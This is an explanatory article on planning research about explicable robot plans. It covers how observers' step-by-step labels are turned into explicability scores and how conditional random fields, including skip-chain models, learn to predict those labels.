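# Learning explicability scores from human judgments of robot plans

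## What is an explicable plan, and why would a robot have to learn what one looks like?

An explicable plan is a sequence of robot actions that fits what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects the robot to do. The idea belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software finds actions that will achieve a given goal. Planning software normally searches for the most efficient sequence, which can look strange to people nearby. An explicability score rates how well a plan fits an observer's expectations, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A small group of researchers, most of them at Arizona State University, has tried to learn such scores from people's judgments of robot plans.

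In an example from *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), a robot has to darken a room that is too bright. It can adjust the window blinds, switch off the lights, or block the sunlight by standing in front of the window. Standing there may well use the least battery power, since the robot only has to drive to the window and stop. That plan works, but a person would have expected the robot to use the blinds or the switch. Zhang and colleagues worry that when people cannot make sense of a robot's behaviour, it adds to their mental load and may put them at risk.

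### One robot, two models

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) set out the standard form of a planning problem in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about this line of research. A state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, such as "the blinds are open" and "the robot is by the door". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Lowering the blinds might require the robot to be at the window, and would replace "blinds open" with "blinds closed". Each action also has a cost. The problem also needs an initial state and a goal, and the goal usually mentions only a few facts and leaves the rest open. The goal "the room is dark" therefore allows the odd solution, in which the robot parks against the glass. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial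 state to one where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

The robot plans with the robot model, its own description of things such as what it can do and how much effort each action takes. The observer's beliefs about the same things make up the human's model of the robot. This is easy to confuse with a model of the human, which earlier work on "human-aware" planning gave robots so that they could anticipate what a person would do and keep out of her way or help. The human's model of the robot is one level deeper, since it describes what the person believes about the robot.

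The two models can differ on almost anything, including the current state, the robot's abilities, the costs of its actions, and even how good a planner it is. *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) describes an autonomous car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. Its sensing and steering may justify them, but a passenger who assumes the car has the same driving skills as she does will find them reckless. The paper also shows a small maze in which some cells have glass floors. Crossing glass has a high cost for this robot because the reflections force it to use special sensors. An observer who does not know this expects the direct route of four moves, but the robot's lowest-cost route takes six.

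A robot that knew the human's model exactly would still need its own, because the plan the human expects may be impossible. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati give the example of a robot waiter whose customers expect it to pass between two tables. The robot has to go around them, so none of its possible plans match what they expect. The expected plan can only guide its search. Where that plan is impossible or too inefficient, the robot can instead try to change the human's model, for instance by telling the observer about the glass floor. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) presents a planner that weighs such an explanation against a less efficient but more expected plan.

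### Explicability, predictability and legibility

Researchers have studied two properties closely related to explicability. All three concern how an observer interprets a robot's behaviour, but they differ in what the observer already knows.

When an observer knows the robot's goal, a plan is explicable if the behaviour fits what she expects for that goal, and predictable if she can foresee the rest after seeing the beginning. When she does not know the goal, behaviour is legible if it reveals which of several goals the robot is pursuing. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues use the example of a household robot that picks up a knife while helping with dinner. Legible behaviour lets a person see that the robot means to slice vegetables, and predictable behaviour lets her see in which order it will slice them.

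A plan can have one of these properties and lack another. When several equally short routes lead to a known goal, any of them is explicable, but an observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. A plan can also start with a less explicable move and then be easier to predict. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit five numbered targets. Its shortest tour starts at target 5, and an observer can then guess that 4 comes next but not how the robot will order the other three. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, the first move may be a little surprising, but the remaining order, 2-3-4-5, becomes easy to guess.

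Legibility can also conflict with expectation. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, consider a robot hand reaching for one of two objects on a table. People who know the target expect the hand to reach straight for it, but that motion leaves an uninformed observer unsure which object is the target. A path that bends away from the wrong object makes the target clear sooner but looks less natural. They compare this with handwriting, since nobody expects a friend's diary to be in the careful script she uses for other people. An earlier version of this work, *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), called the two properties "fundamentally different and often contradictory".

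The terminology also starts to get confusing with that pair of papers. Dragan and Srinivasa define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal, which is nearly what planning researchers mean by explicable. But Zhang and colleagues say their own "predictability" is similar to what the motion papers call legibility. Their first preprint, *Plan Explainability and Predictability for Cobots* by Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati (2015), used "explainability" for what they later called explicability. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) calls behaviour that the user expects "interpretable". Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, wrote a taxonomy to sort out what they called "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics".

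| Work | Fits expectations for a known goal | Lets the observer foresee the rest | Reveals an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa | predictable | no separate word | legible |
| Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati | explainable | predictable | goal already known |
| Zhang and colleagues | explicable | predictable | goal already known |
| Fisac and colleagues | predictable | *t*-predictable, after *t* actions | legible |
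| Chakraborti and colleagues | explicable | predictable | legible or transparent |

The definitions also make different assumptions about what the observer believes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, point out that legibility assumes she has several hypotheses about the robot, one of them true. Predictability and explicability assume she has a single hypothesis, and only explicability allows it to be wrong. This is why explicability in particular requires the robot to learn about the observer, because it cannot infer her expectations from its own model.

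Expectation also differs from preference, though less clearly. In the 2015 preprint, the third way to darken the room was to break the light bulbs, and Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati called the other two options "more desirable". Hardly anyone would expect or want a robot to smash bulbs, so the example cannot separate the two ideas. A robot standing at the window does no damage, and the 2017 paper refers to expectation instead. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that the distinction matters much to the planning algorithm, but it matters to anyone collecting judgments, because a low score may reflect dislike when the researcher meant to measure surprise. They thought the experiments behind the first learned scores could have had this problem.

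### The objective and its missing term

Zhang and colleagues state the robot's problem as a trade-off. Among the plans $\pi$ that achieve the goal in the robot model, the robot should choose the one that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi_H)$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the plan that the human expects, dist measures how much two plans differ, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much cost the robot will accept to match what the human expects. Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking the window costs 2 units and lies at distance 0.8 from the expected plan, while lowering the blinds costs 5 and is the expected plan, so its distance is 0. With $\alpha = 1$ the totals are 2.8 and 5, so the robot blocks the window. With $\alpha = 5$ they are 6 and 5, so it lowers the blinds, as it does for any $\alpha$ above 3.75.

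The robot can compute the first term from its own model. The second term requires $\pi_H$, which the robot could get only by planning with the human's model, and it cannot see that model. Zhang, Zhuo and Kambhampati add that this model is hard for a person to convey and may not have the same form as the robot's. If the robot used its own model instead, the expected plan would be its own optimal plan, the distance would be zero, and the objective would be back to minimising cost. Even a robot that had the human's model would need a measure of distance that tracks what people find strange.

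Motion planning can often avoid this problem. Researchers can reasonably assume that people expect a robot to take a short, direct path, so they can write that expectation down without asking anyone. Dragan and Srinivasa still list finding out what each observer expects a robot to optimise as a key challenge, however. Tasks made of many different actions have no such default. Motion alone also does not determine how people interpret a task. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a cup and a robot carrying a knife may follow exactly the same path.

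Distance to an expected plan is not the only way to define explicability. In the Bayesian account of 2020, the observer weighs several possible models of the robot against a special one, $\mathcal{M}^0$, which stands for "I do not know what this robot is doing" and treats every behaviour as equally likely. The explicability of an observed behaviour $\tau$ is then proportional to the probability she leaves on all the other models:

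$$E(\tau) \propto \sum_{\mathcal{M} \neq \mathcal{M}^0} P(\mathcal{M} \mid \tau)$$

With just one ordinary model, and a likelihood that falls exponentially as a plan's cost rises above the optimum, this reduces to a distance measured in cost. Unlike a bare distance, though, it implies that when two plans are equally far from the optimum, the one with many better alternatives should surprise the observer more.

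### Two ways to fill the gap

The first route does not require working out the human's model of the robot. Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by attaching abstract tasks to its actions, so that they see a series of arm movements as "picking up the cup". They ask people to name the task that each step serves, train a conditional random field (a model that labels all the steps of a sequence together) to predict those names for new plans, and derive the score from the share of steps that receive a name. The predicted labels are used in place of the distance.

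Chakraborti and colleagues object that people may be able to name a task for every step of a plan they did not expect. The example of the darkened room supports this objection, at least in principle. An observer who knows the goal might watch the robot stop at the window, realise that it is blocking the light, and label the step accordingly, even though she would not have predicted it. How much this matters depends on whether people who find a step odd leave it unlabelled.

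Kulkarni and colleagues took the second route and wrote down the human's model. People in their study scored robot plans, then answered a questionnaire about their assumptions about the robot. The researchers used the answers to build a planning model in the same formal language as the robot's own. A planner can use this model to generate the plan a person would expect. Three standard measures compare that plan with the robot's by actions, causal links and states, and a regression learns to predict people's scores from these distances. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati suggest that in homes and on factory floors, where there are settled norms for doing a job, a designer could write the model from those norms.

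Both routes have drawbacks. Labelling requires a list of tasks for every domain and people to annotate plans, and it never produces the expected plan itself. The second route produces one, but only if the written model is right and people expect whatever is optimal in it, which assumes that the observer plans flawlessly. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati concede that nobody knows which plan a person has in mind when she judges a robot, so the closest plan from the written model is used as a substitute. Human judgments may reduce the problem, as Chakraborti and colleagues expected scores learned from people, by either route, to reflect some of people's limits as planners.

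The two routes appeared within about a year of each other. The labelling idea came first, in the preprint of November 2015. Kulkarni and colleagues followed in 2016 and credited the preprint with the original motivation for explicable task plans. The 2017 paper changed "explainability" to "explicability" and added an evaluation with a physical robot. By then Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati were already describing the field by whether a planner's guide to human expectations comes from a known human model or from learning. The taxonomy followed in 2018 and the Bayesian account in 2020, and the later book calls the routes "model-free" and "model-based". Many of the same people wrote these works, so their agreement on the framing does not independently confirm it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still cites both founding papers.

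## What are people asked to label, and how do the labels become a score?

In the labelling method, people go through a plan and name the task that each step serves. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a rover on a grid of nine squares, numbered 0 to 8. The rover starts on square 5. Squares 2 and 4 have boxes on them, and square 3 is a storage area with room for one box. The rover can drive to a neighbouring square, load a box, unload it in the storage area, or observe a location. The human observer knows that the rover's goal is to put a box into storage and observe two marked squares, one of which is square 0.

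The annotator labels each step of the rover's plan before seeing the next, choosing from three tasks: COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. The names leave out details such as which box the rover is collecting, since these may not matter to an observer. She gives each step one label for the task it seems to serve and another for the task she expects next. If she cannot connect a step with any task, she gives it the empty label.

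| Step | What the rover does | Task now | Task expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts on square 5 | START | COLLECT |
| 1 | drives from 5 to 4 | COLLECT | STORE |
| 2 | loads the box on 4 | COLLECT | STORE |
| 3 | drives from 4 to 1 | OBSERVE | STORE |
| 4 | drives from 1 back to 4 | empty | empty |

After step 2 the rover has a box and the storage area is next to it, so the annotator expects it to go there. It drives to square 1 instead, but that is next to a square the rover has to observe, so she can still label the step OBSERVE. The rover then returns to the square it just left without having observed anything. This move seems to have no purpose, so she gives it the empty label. Zhang and colleagues made up these labels to show how an annotator might reason.

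### From labels to a number

The explicability score is the share of steps with a non-empty label. For a plan $\pi$ with steps $a_1$ to $a_N$, where $L(a_i)$ is the label for the task that step $a_i$ serves,

$$\theta_\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[L(a_i) \neq \emptyset]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The start does not count as a step. Three of the rover's first four steps have a task label, so its score at that point is 0.75. If the distance in the robot's objective is 1 minus the score, the plan so far is 0.25 from what the observer expects.

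Step 3 counts in full even though it surprised the annotator. If only the steps she had predicted counted, the score would be 2/4. The ratio therefore measures whether an observer can make sense of a step after seeing it, which is a weaker condition than expecting it. Fisac and colleagues interpret explicability similarly. They write that in their setting it would measure whether any continuation of the plan reaches the goal, whereas their own measure depends on whether the observer can work out which continuation the robot has chosen.

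Zhang and colleagues use the second column of labels for a separate predictability score. Let $L^{+}(a_i)$ be the label for the task that the annotator expects next, and let $a_j$ be the first later step whose current label differs from that of $a_i$ (or the last step, if there is none). Then

$$\beta_\pi = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|L(a_i)|=1 \ \text{and}\ \big(L^{+}(a_i)=L(a_j)\ \text{or}\ L^{+}(a_i)=\dots=L^{+}(a_N)=\emptyset\big)\big]$$

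A step counts if it has exactly one current task and the annotator correctly predicted the next one. It also counts if she expects no further task from that step to the end of the plan. This time the sum includes the start, so it has $N+1$ terms.

In the rover example, only the start counts toward the predictability score. The annotator expected COLLECT, and the rover went on to collect a box. At steps 1 and 2 she expected STORE, but OBSERVE came next. At step 3 she expected STORE again, but the following step has the empty label, which counts as different, so step 3 would fail even if the rover then drove straight to the storage area. The predictability score is 1/5, or 0.2, compared with 0.75 for explicability.

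Zhang and colleagues measured only explicability when they tested the method on a physical robot, because they had limited access to participants and the two scores are correlated by definition. A step with the empty label lowers both scores. Results for one may still not carry over to the other, because the rover's scores show that a plan can make sense at most steps and be hard to foresee.

### Other ways of asking

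When real people did the labelling, they had little choice of tasks. In the physical robot study, 13 people watched videos of a robot stacking blocks and judged whether each step served the only task label, "building tower". Zhang and colleagues used all three rover labels in a larger simulated test, but they assigned those labels with a rule they had written.

Other researchers asked the yes-or-no question directly. In *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, Zakershahrak and Zhang (2019) had people direct a simulated robot around a disaster site. Participants chose which location the robot should visit next and said after each robot action whether it made sense. The robot could detect obstacles missing from their floor plan, so it did not always take the path they expected. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, a version of the study that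 introduced the plan-distance route, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) had people score each action of a simulated car as 1 if it was explicable and 0 if it was not, then computed the same ratio from the answers.

A yes-or-no answer cannot show what the annotator thinks the robot is doing. At step 3 she thought the rover was on its way to observe square 0, but it turned back before doing so. Her OBSERVE label records that misreading, while a "yes, this makes sense" would hide it. A list of tasks can also mislead. If the rover drove off to recharge, an annotator who understood this would find no suitable label, and the step would look inexplicable. The empty label can also mean doubt as well as pointlessness. In the simulated rover test, a step that seemed to serve two tasks equally well got the empty label.

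The timing of the question also varies. The rover's annotator labels each step before seeing the next, whereas participants in the car study gave their scores after seeing the simulation. Timing could affect the labels because people may revise a label in hindsight.

Some studies asked people to look for faults. In *Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming*, Gong and Zhang showed online participants the actions of a simulated household robot one at a time. The robot had to make coffee and clean the bathroom, and participants did not know where it would find the coffee maker, the vacuum cleaner or the keys. They pressed "QUESTIONABLE" if an action did not seem explicable and "CONTINUE" otherwise. The researchers had inserted an average of 1.75 random actions per plan. They told participants this and assessed how well they could tell the random actions from the valid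 ones. Participants flagged an average of 3.03 actions per plan when the robot did not announce its intentions and 2.48 when it did. Without the announcements, they therefore flagged at least 1.28 valid actions per plan on average. People looking for inserted errors are likely to be more suspicious than people working near a robot, so these counts may exaggerate how often people find a robot strange.

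*Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes a similar test in which 150 recruits supervised a simulated rover and decided whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were random, and the researchers discarded every response that missed either of them, which left 94 people. These people flagged an average of 4.9 to 8.8 actions, depending on how the rover explained itself, which would correspond to explicability scores of about 0.84 to 0.71. The filter removes careless answers, but it also removes anyone who found a reason for a random action. Those people would probably have found reasons for other odd actions too, so the filter may lower the scores.

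Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, used a graded scale, which captures how strange a step is in a way that none of these questions does. They gave 33 people written descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, and asked how surprised they were, from 1 to 5, and whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If half the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about 77% would want one at the next level up, a difference that a yes-or-no label would discard.

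Asking people whether a step surprises them can also give a different answer from asking whether it makes sense. In an example from the same paper, a user asks a robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. She expects it to go to the table first, but it goes to the dishwasher and opens it. An annotator could easily label this step as part of loading the dishwasher, so it would count as fully explicable even though it surprised her.

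In the block-stacking study, participants also rated how comprehensible each whole plan was, from 1 to 10. Their ratings broadly agreed with their step labels, although they gave each rating just after labelling the same plan. A whole-plan rating can reflect how serious a problem was and whether the robot failed to do something. If a car changes lanes without signalling, there is no signalling step to label, so an annotator can only record the omission by marking down another step. But a low whole-plan rating does not show which step caused it.

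| Question | Used by | What the answer records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which task does this step serve? | Zhang and colleagues, rover example | the purpose the annotator sees, if any | how strange the step is |
| Does this step make sense? | Zakershahrak and Zhang; Kulkarni and colleagues | whether she accepts the step | her reason, and how strange the step is |
| Is this step questionable? | Gong and Zhang | whether she suspects a fault | her reason, and how strange the step is |
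| How surprising is this action, from 1 to 5? | Wang and colleagues | her degree of surprise | the purpose she sees |
| How comprehensible was the plan, from 1 to 10? | Zhang and colleagues, block stacking | her overall impression | which step was at fault |

For continuous motion, which has no separate steps to label, researchers have asked people to choose between two behaviours.

### Every step counts equally

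A single inexplicable step lowers a four-step plan's score to 0.75 but a 20-step plan's only to 0.95. Harmless detours and alarming steps count equally, so a 20-step plan with five small detours scores 0.75, while one with a single dangerous step scores 0.95.

The score also depends on how finely the robot model divides up the behaviour. In the car study, a lane change consists of three consecutive "squeeze" actions, so a car that changes lanes and only then switches on its indicator takes four steps. If annotators object only to the late signal, the plan scores 0.75. If the model had treated the lane change as one action, the same behaviour would score 0.5.

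Annotators may partly make up for this because they judge steps in context, so one bad decision can make several steps look wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a delivery robot that sometimes stacked cups on electronic devices to save trips. Some of the plans with stacking got the lowest scores in the study. People may have marked down the steps around the stacking too, but we can't tell from the average scores.

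Later work changed what goes into the average. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) replaces the yes-or-no label with the probability that the robot's next action begins a plan the observer has in mind. A step can be slightly or very unexpected, but every step still has the same weight. This also changes what the scores mean. In a test with a taxi that had to pick up four of eight guests, the plan designed to be most expected scored only 0.161, because several other pickups were plausible at each point. Under the labelling ratio, each of those pickups could have counted as 1.

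Gong and Zhang use a stricter measure when their robot has to decide what to announce. They compute the probability that every remaining step will get a task label. This can never be higher than the probability for the least understandable step, so a single baffling step gives a low score however many ordinary steps surround it. The drawback is that small doubts about each step can also give a long plan a low score. If each of 20 steps independently had a 95% chance of getting a label, the chance that all of them would get one would be only about 36%.

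### Padding a plan

A robot could also raise the ratio by adding explicable steps. A plan with 8 explicable steps out of 10 scores 0.8. Adding ten more explicable steps raises the score to 0.9 (18 out of 20), although the two strange steps are still there. If each step has a cost of 1, the extra steps add 10 to the plan's cost and reduce its distance by 0.1, so the robot would choose the longer plan when the weight $\alpha$ is above 100.

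Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas seem to allow this, especially when $\alpha$ is large. They reply that a robot is unlikely to add steps at will and still have people label them as explicable, because the label depends on the context as well as the action. For example, driving to square 4 made sense when the rover was going to fetch a box, but not when it had just come from there.

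In the simulated test, the labeling rule gives a step the empty label unless the step shortens the remaining plan. Suppose the rover pads its plan by driving back and forth between two squares. Each move away from the goal gets the empty label, and each move back may get a task label. Ten such moves add at most five explicable steps, so the plan with 8 out of 10 would end up with at most 13 out of 20, or 0.65. This padding pulls the score towards 0.5, so it lowers any score above that but could still raise a very low one, for example from 2 out of 10 (0.2) to 7 out of 20 (0.35).

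The reply is weaker when the extra steps have an apparent purpose. A delivery robot that carries three parcels one at a time takes many more steps than one that carries them together, yet an observer may find every trip sensible. The extra steps would then reduce the effect of an odd step elsewhere in the plan on the score. A broad label such as "building tower" makes such padding easier, since it can cover almost anything the robot does with a block. The planner also uses predicted labels, so padding works if the learned model labels the extra steps, even if an observer would not.

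In the disaster-site study, the reply does not apply to human actions, which Zakershahrak and Zhang counted as explicable by default, while conceding that one could dispute this. If a robot takes ten steps and six of them make sense, the score is 0.6. Four commands from the person raise it to 10 out of 14, or 0.71, even if she gave them because the robot was confusing her. Adding sensible steps affects their planner less than their score, because the planner's search multiplies the inexplicable share by the length of the plan. This gives the number of inexplicable steps, which in this example stays at four however many sensible steps are added.

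## How does a sequence labeler learn which steps people will find strange?

People can label a few dozen plans, but a planner may have to compare thousands before the robot moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a model on plans that people have labelled, then compute the score from the labels the model predicts.

A model that classified each step separately would often mislabel steps, because a step's label depends on its context. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) describes the same problem with text. "New York" is a place, but in "New York Times" it is part of an organisation's name. A conditional random field (CRF) instead gives a probability to each possible sequence of labels for the whole plan, so one step's label can affect those of its neighbours.

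### Linear-chain CRFs

Let $x_t$ stand for the facts that the computer has about step $t$ of a plan, and $y_t$ for the step's label. The computer has the facts for every plan. It has the labels only for the training plans, and has to predict them for all others. In a linear-chain CRF, the probability of a whole sequence of labels is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \exp\Big(\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_k\, f_k(y_t, y_{t-1}, x_t)\Big)$$

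Each feature $f_k$ is a yes-or-no test, equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. A test can combine a label with a fact, such as "the label is COLLECT and the action is loading", or compare two neighbouring labels, such as "this label and the previous one are both empty". Each "yes" adds the weight $w_k$, which can be negative, to the sequence's total. The exponential turns every total into a positive number. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these numbers over all possible label sequences for the plan, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is a linear chain because each label is directly linked only to the labels just before and after it.

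Zhang and colleagues also considered the hidden Markov model, an older kind of sequence model, but chose CRFs because they make fewer assumptions about the data. A hidden Markov model has to model how likely the facts are, while a CRF takes the facts as given and models only the labels. Modeling the facts is difficult when they overlap. For example, once a rover has loaded a box, the rover's location also determines the box's location, so a model that treats the two locations as independent counts the same evidence twice.

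### A three-step example

Suppose the rover loads a box on square 4, next to the storage area. It then drives to square 5, where it has nothing to do, and back to square 4. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two labels, task (T) and empty (∅), and four tests with invented weights.

| Test | Weight |
|---|---|
| The label is T and the action is loading a box | 2 |
| The label is ∅ and the rover is on square 5 with a box | 2 |
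| The label is T and the rover has just driven to square 4 with a box | 0.5 |
| Two neighbouring labels are the same | 1 |

The sequence T ∅ ∅ gets 2 points for the loading, 2 for the trip to square 5 and none for the return. It gets 1 more because the last two labels match, so its total is 5. There are eight possible sequences:

| Labels | Total | exp(total) | Probability | Explicability score |
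|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ∅ ∅ | 5 | 148.4 | 0.336 | 0.33 |
| T T T | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.204 | 1 |
| T ∅ T | 4.5 | 90.0 | 0.204 | 0.67 |
| ∅ ∅ ∅ | 4 | 54.6 | 0.124 | 0 |
| ∅ ∅ T | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.075 | 0.33 |
| T T ∅ | 3 | 20.1 | 0.045 | 0.67 |
| ∅ T T | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.010 | 0.67 |
| ∅ T ∅ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.33 |

The numbers in the third column add up to $Z = 441.7$, and dividing each by this sum gives the probability of its sequence. The most probable sequence is T ∅ ∅, so the plan's predicted explicability score is 1/3. Without the weight for matching neighbours, the most probable sequence would be T ∅ T and the score would be 2/3. On its own, the return trip is slightly more likely to be labelled a task than empty, but it comes right after a pointless trip, and the weight for matching neighbours makes empty the more probable label.

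Even the best sequence has only about a one in three chance of being right. If we average the scores of all eight sequences, weighted by their probabilities, we get 0.51 rather than 0.33. A planner that uses only the best sequence could therefore rank two plans differently from one that uses the average.

Listing every sequence is practical only for very short plans. With the rover's three task labels and the empty label, a 20-step plan has $4^{20}$ possible sequences, which is more than a trillion. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best sequence in a single pass. At each step, for each label, it keeps only the highest total among the sequences ending in that label. In the example, these totals are 2 for T and 0 for ∅ after the loading, then 3 and 4 after the trip to square 5, and 4.5 and 5 after the return. The final 5 came from the 4, which came from the 2, so the best sequence is T ∅ ∅.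 For the 20-step plan, the algorithm makes about 300 comparisons. A similar pass gives $Z$ by adding up exponentials instead of keeping the maximum.

The links also let later steps affect earlier labels. If the loading were the only step in the plan, its probability of getting a task label would be 0.88. Adding the trip to square 5 lowers this to 0.78. A CRF that labels a complete plan therefore uses information that the rover's annotator did not have, since she labelled each step before seeing the next.

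### Learning the weights

In practice, the weights come from training, which searches for the values that make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. If $x^{(i)}$ and $y^{(i)}$ are the facts and labels of training plan $i$, the usual objective is to maximise

$$\ell(w) = \sum_i \log p\big(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big) - \sum_k \frac{w_k^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term penalises large weights, so that a few tests do not dominate the predictions. A smaller $\sigma^2$ makes the penalty stronger.

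The training program adjusts each weight by comparing how often the weight's test comes out "yes" in the annotators' labels with the average number expected under the model's current probabilities. Suppose an annotator labelled the example plan T ∅ T. None of her neighbouring labels match, but the model expects an average of 1.12 matches under the weights above, so training lowers the weight for matching neighbours. She gave the return trip a task label, which the model gives a probability of only 0.49, so training raises the weight for that label on a return trip. The program repeats this over all the plans until the counts agree as closely as the penalty allows.

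Sutton and McCallum point out that this objective has exactly one peak, so training cannot get stuck short of the best fit to the training labels. But those labels can still be a poor guide to what people find strange. If they come from one unusual annotator or from a rule, the model learns to imitate that annotator or rule.

### What the model has to go on

Zhang and colleagues gave their model two kinds of facts about each step, which they call plan features. These are the description of the action and the state of the world after it. The rover's first step in their example has these features:

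- the action is "navigate"
- the rover is on square 4
- one box is on square 2
- the other box is on square 4
- the storage area is on square 3

The computer can produce all of these from the robot model, without sensors or human input. Sutton and McCallum recommend turning facts that have no natural order into separate yes-or-no tests, since square 4 is not "twice" square 2. But a weight learned for one square or object does not carry over to another, so Zhang and colleagues also trained on copies of their block-stacking plans with the blocks renamed.

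In a preprint of the same paper, Zhang and colleagues suggested two more kinds of features. The first kind would describe the robot's motion, such as how smoothly it moves. For example, people might interpret a robot crossing a river as swimming, pedalling or propelling itself, depending on how it moves. The second kind would describe the robot's effect on people nearby, such as how close it is to them and what they are doing. A robot that is still planning would have to predict where people will be, which adds another source of error. The rover test used only the plan features.

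The plan features leave out where the robot has been. A rover that arrives on square 4 with a box has the same features whether it is bringing the box from square 5 for the first time or returning from a pointless detour. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear chain is "very limited in capturing history information", though they found it sufficient for their test domains. They add in the preprint that a linear chain does not directly model patterns across several states, such as driving back and forth, and they expect more general CRFs to do better.

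But part of this problem comes from the choice of features. Sutton and McCallum explain that a test in a linear-chain CRF can use facts from any step in the sequence. A test such as "the rover was on this square two steps ago" would pick out the return to square 4 without any change to the chain. The chain restricts only how labels affect each other. In the three-step example, once the label of the middle step is fixed, the label of the first has no effect on the label of the third. This restriction matters if an observer's reading of one step depends on how she reads a much later one.

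### When people change their minds

In Gong and Zhang's example, someone asks a household robot for coffee and expects it to go to the kitchen. The robot goes to a locker in the living room instead, because the coffee maker is there. The person may be confused at first, but she understands the trip when the robot comes back with the coffee maker. She would have given the trip an empty label at the time and the label MAKE COFFEE a few moments later.

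To model this, Gong and Zhang use a skip-chain CRF, which adds direct links between labels that may be far apart. *Collective Segmentation and Labeling of Distant Entities in Information Extraction* (Sutton and McCallum, 2004) introduced the idea for text, using it to find speakers' names in 485 emails announcing seminars. A line such as "Speaker: John Smith" clearly identifies Smith as the speaker, but a later mention of "Professor Smith" may not. Sutton and McCallum linked the labels of identical capitalised words so that the clear case could help with the unclear one. The average number of speaker-name words that the model got wrong in one place but right elsewhere in the same message fell from 30.2 to 4.8. The extra links did not help with seminar starting times, for which the same count rose from 12.6 to 17.

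The formula for the skip-chain has an extra product for the added links:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_t \Psi_t(y_t, y_{t-1}, x) \prod_{(u,v)\in C} \Psi_{uv}(y_u, y_v, x)$$

Each $\Psi$ is the exponential of a weighted sum of tests, as before. The set $C$ contains the pairs of steps that have an extra link. In Gong and Zhang's model, $u$ is the step that looked strange and $v$ is another step that might explain it. The tests for these links use the two labels and the distance between the steps. Distance matters because people remember only a limited amount of what they have recently seen.

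Such a link can change the explicability score. Suppose the robot drives to the living room, opens the locker and takes out the coffee maker. With invented weights, an empty label earns 1.5 points on the drive and 0.5 on opening the locker, a task label earns 3 on taking the coffee maker, and each pair of matching neighbours adds 1. The best sequence is ∅ ∅ T, which totals 6, while T T T totals 5, so the explicability score is 1/3. If a link between the drive and the coffee maker adds 2 points when their labels match, T T T rises to 7 and no other sequence gets above 6, so the score becomes 1.

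The extra links create loops, so the calculation can no longer be done in a single pass along the chain. Sutton and McCallum had to use an approximate method because some of their emails contained dozens of linked words. This is less of a problem for short robot plans. A six-step plan with two task labels and the empty label has only 729 possible label sequences, so a computer can go through them all.

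When an observer changes a label, Gong and Zhang include the plan in the training data twice, once with the original label and no skip-chain features, and once with the revised label and the skip-chain features. The model can therefore represent both the observer's initial confusion and her later understanding. The explicability score then depends on when the observer judges the plan. If one of six steps looks strange at first and makes sense later, the plan's score rises from 0.83 to 1.

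The robot uses the skip-chain to decide what to tell the person. It first looks for strange steps with the labelling method that Zhang and colleagues introduced. It then considers announcing what some of the later steps are for, and fixes the labels of those steps as if the person already knew them. The best announcement makes it most probable that all the remaining steps will get a task label. To save time, the robot considers only moments shortly before the strange step and only the three steps after it. With two possible tasks, this leaves 26 messages for each moment. A template turns the chosen labels into a sentence, such as "I will go to the living room in order to make coffee."

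### What the announcement study tested

Gong and Zhang generated the training labels for this model with a rule based on what they assumed a person would expect, rather than collecting labels from people. To make coffee, the robot should go to the kitchen and get the coffee maker and the beans, and to clean the bathroom, it should get the vacuum cleaner and go to the bathroom. The rule gave steps that fit these expectations the matching task label and all others the empty label. It then gave each strange step the label of the task it turned out to serve.

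This second pass always found a task because the training plans contained no useless steps, so the revised labels include no step that remains strange to the end. Real observers may not revise their judgments this way. They may have forgotten the odd trip by the time its purpose becomes clear, or they may understand the purpose and still think the robot should have gone elsewhere first.

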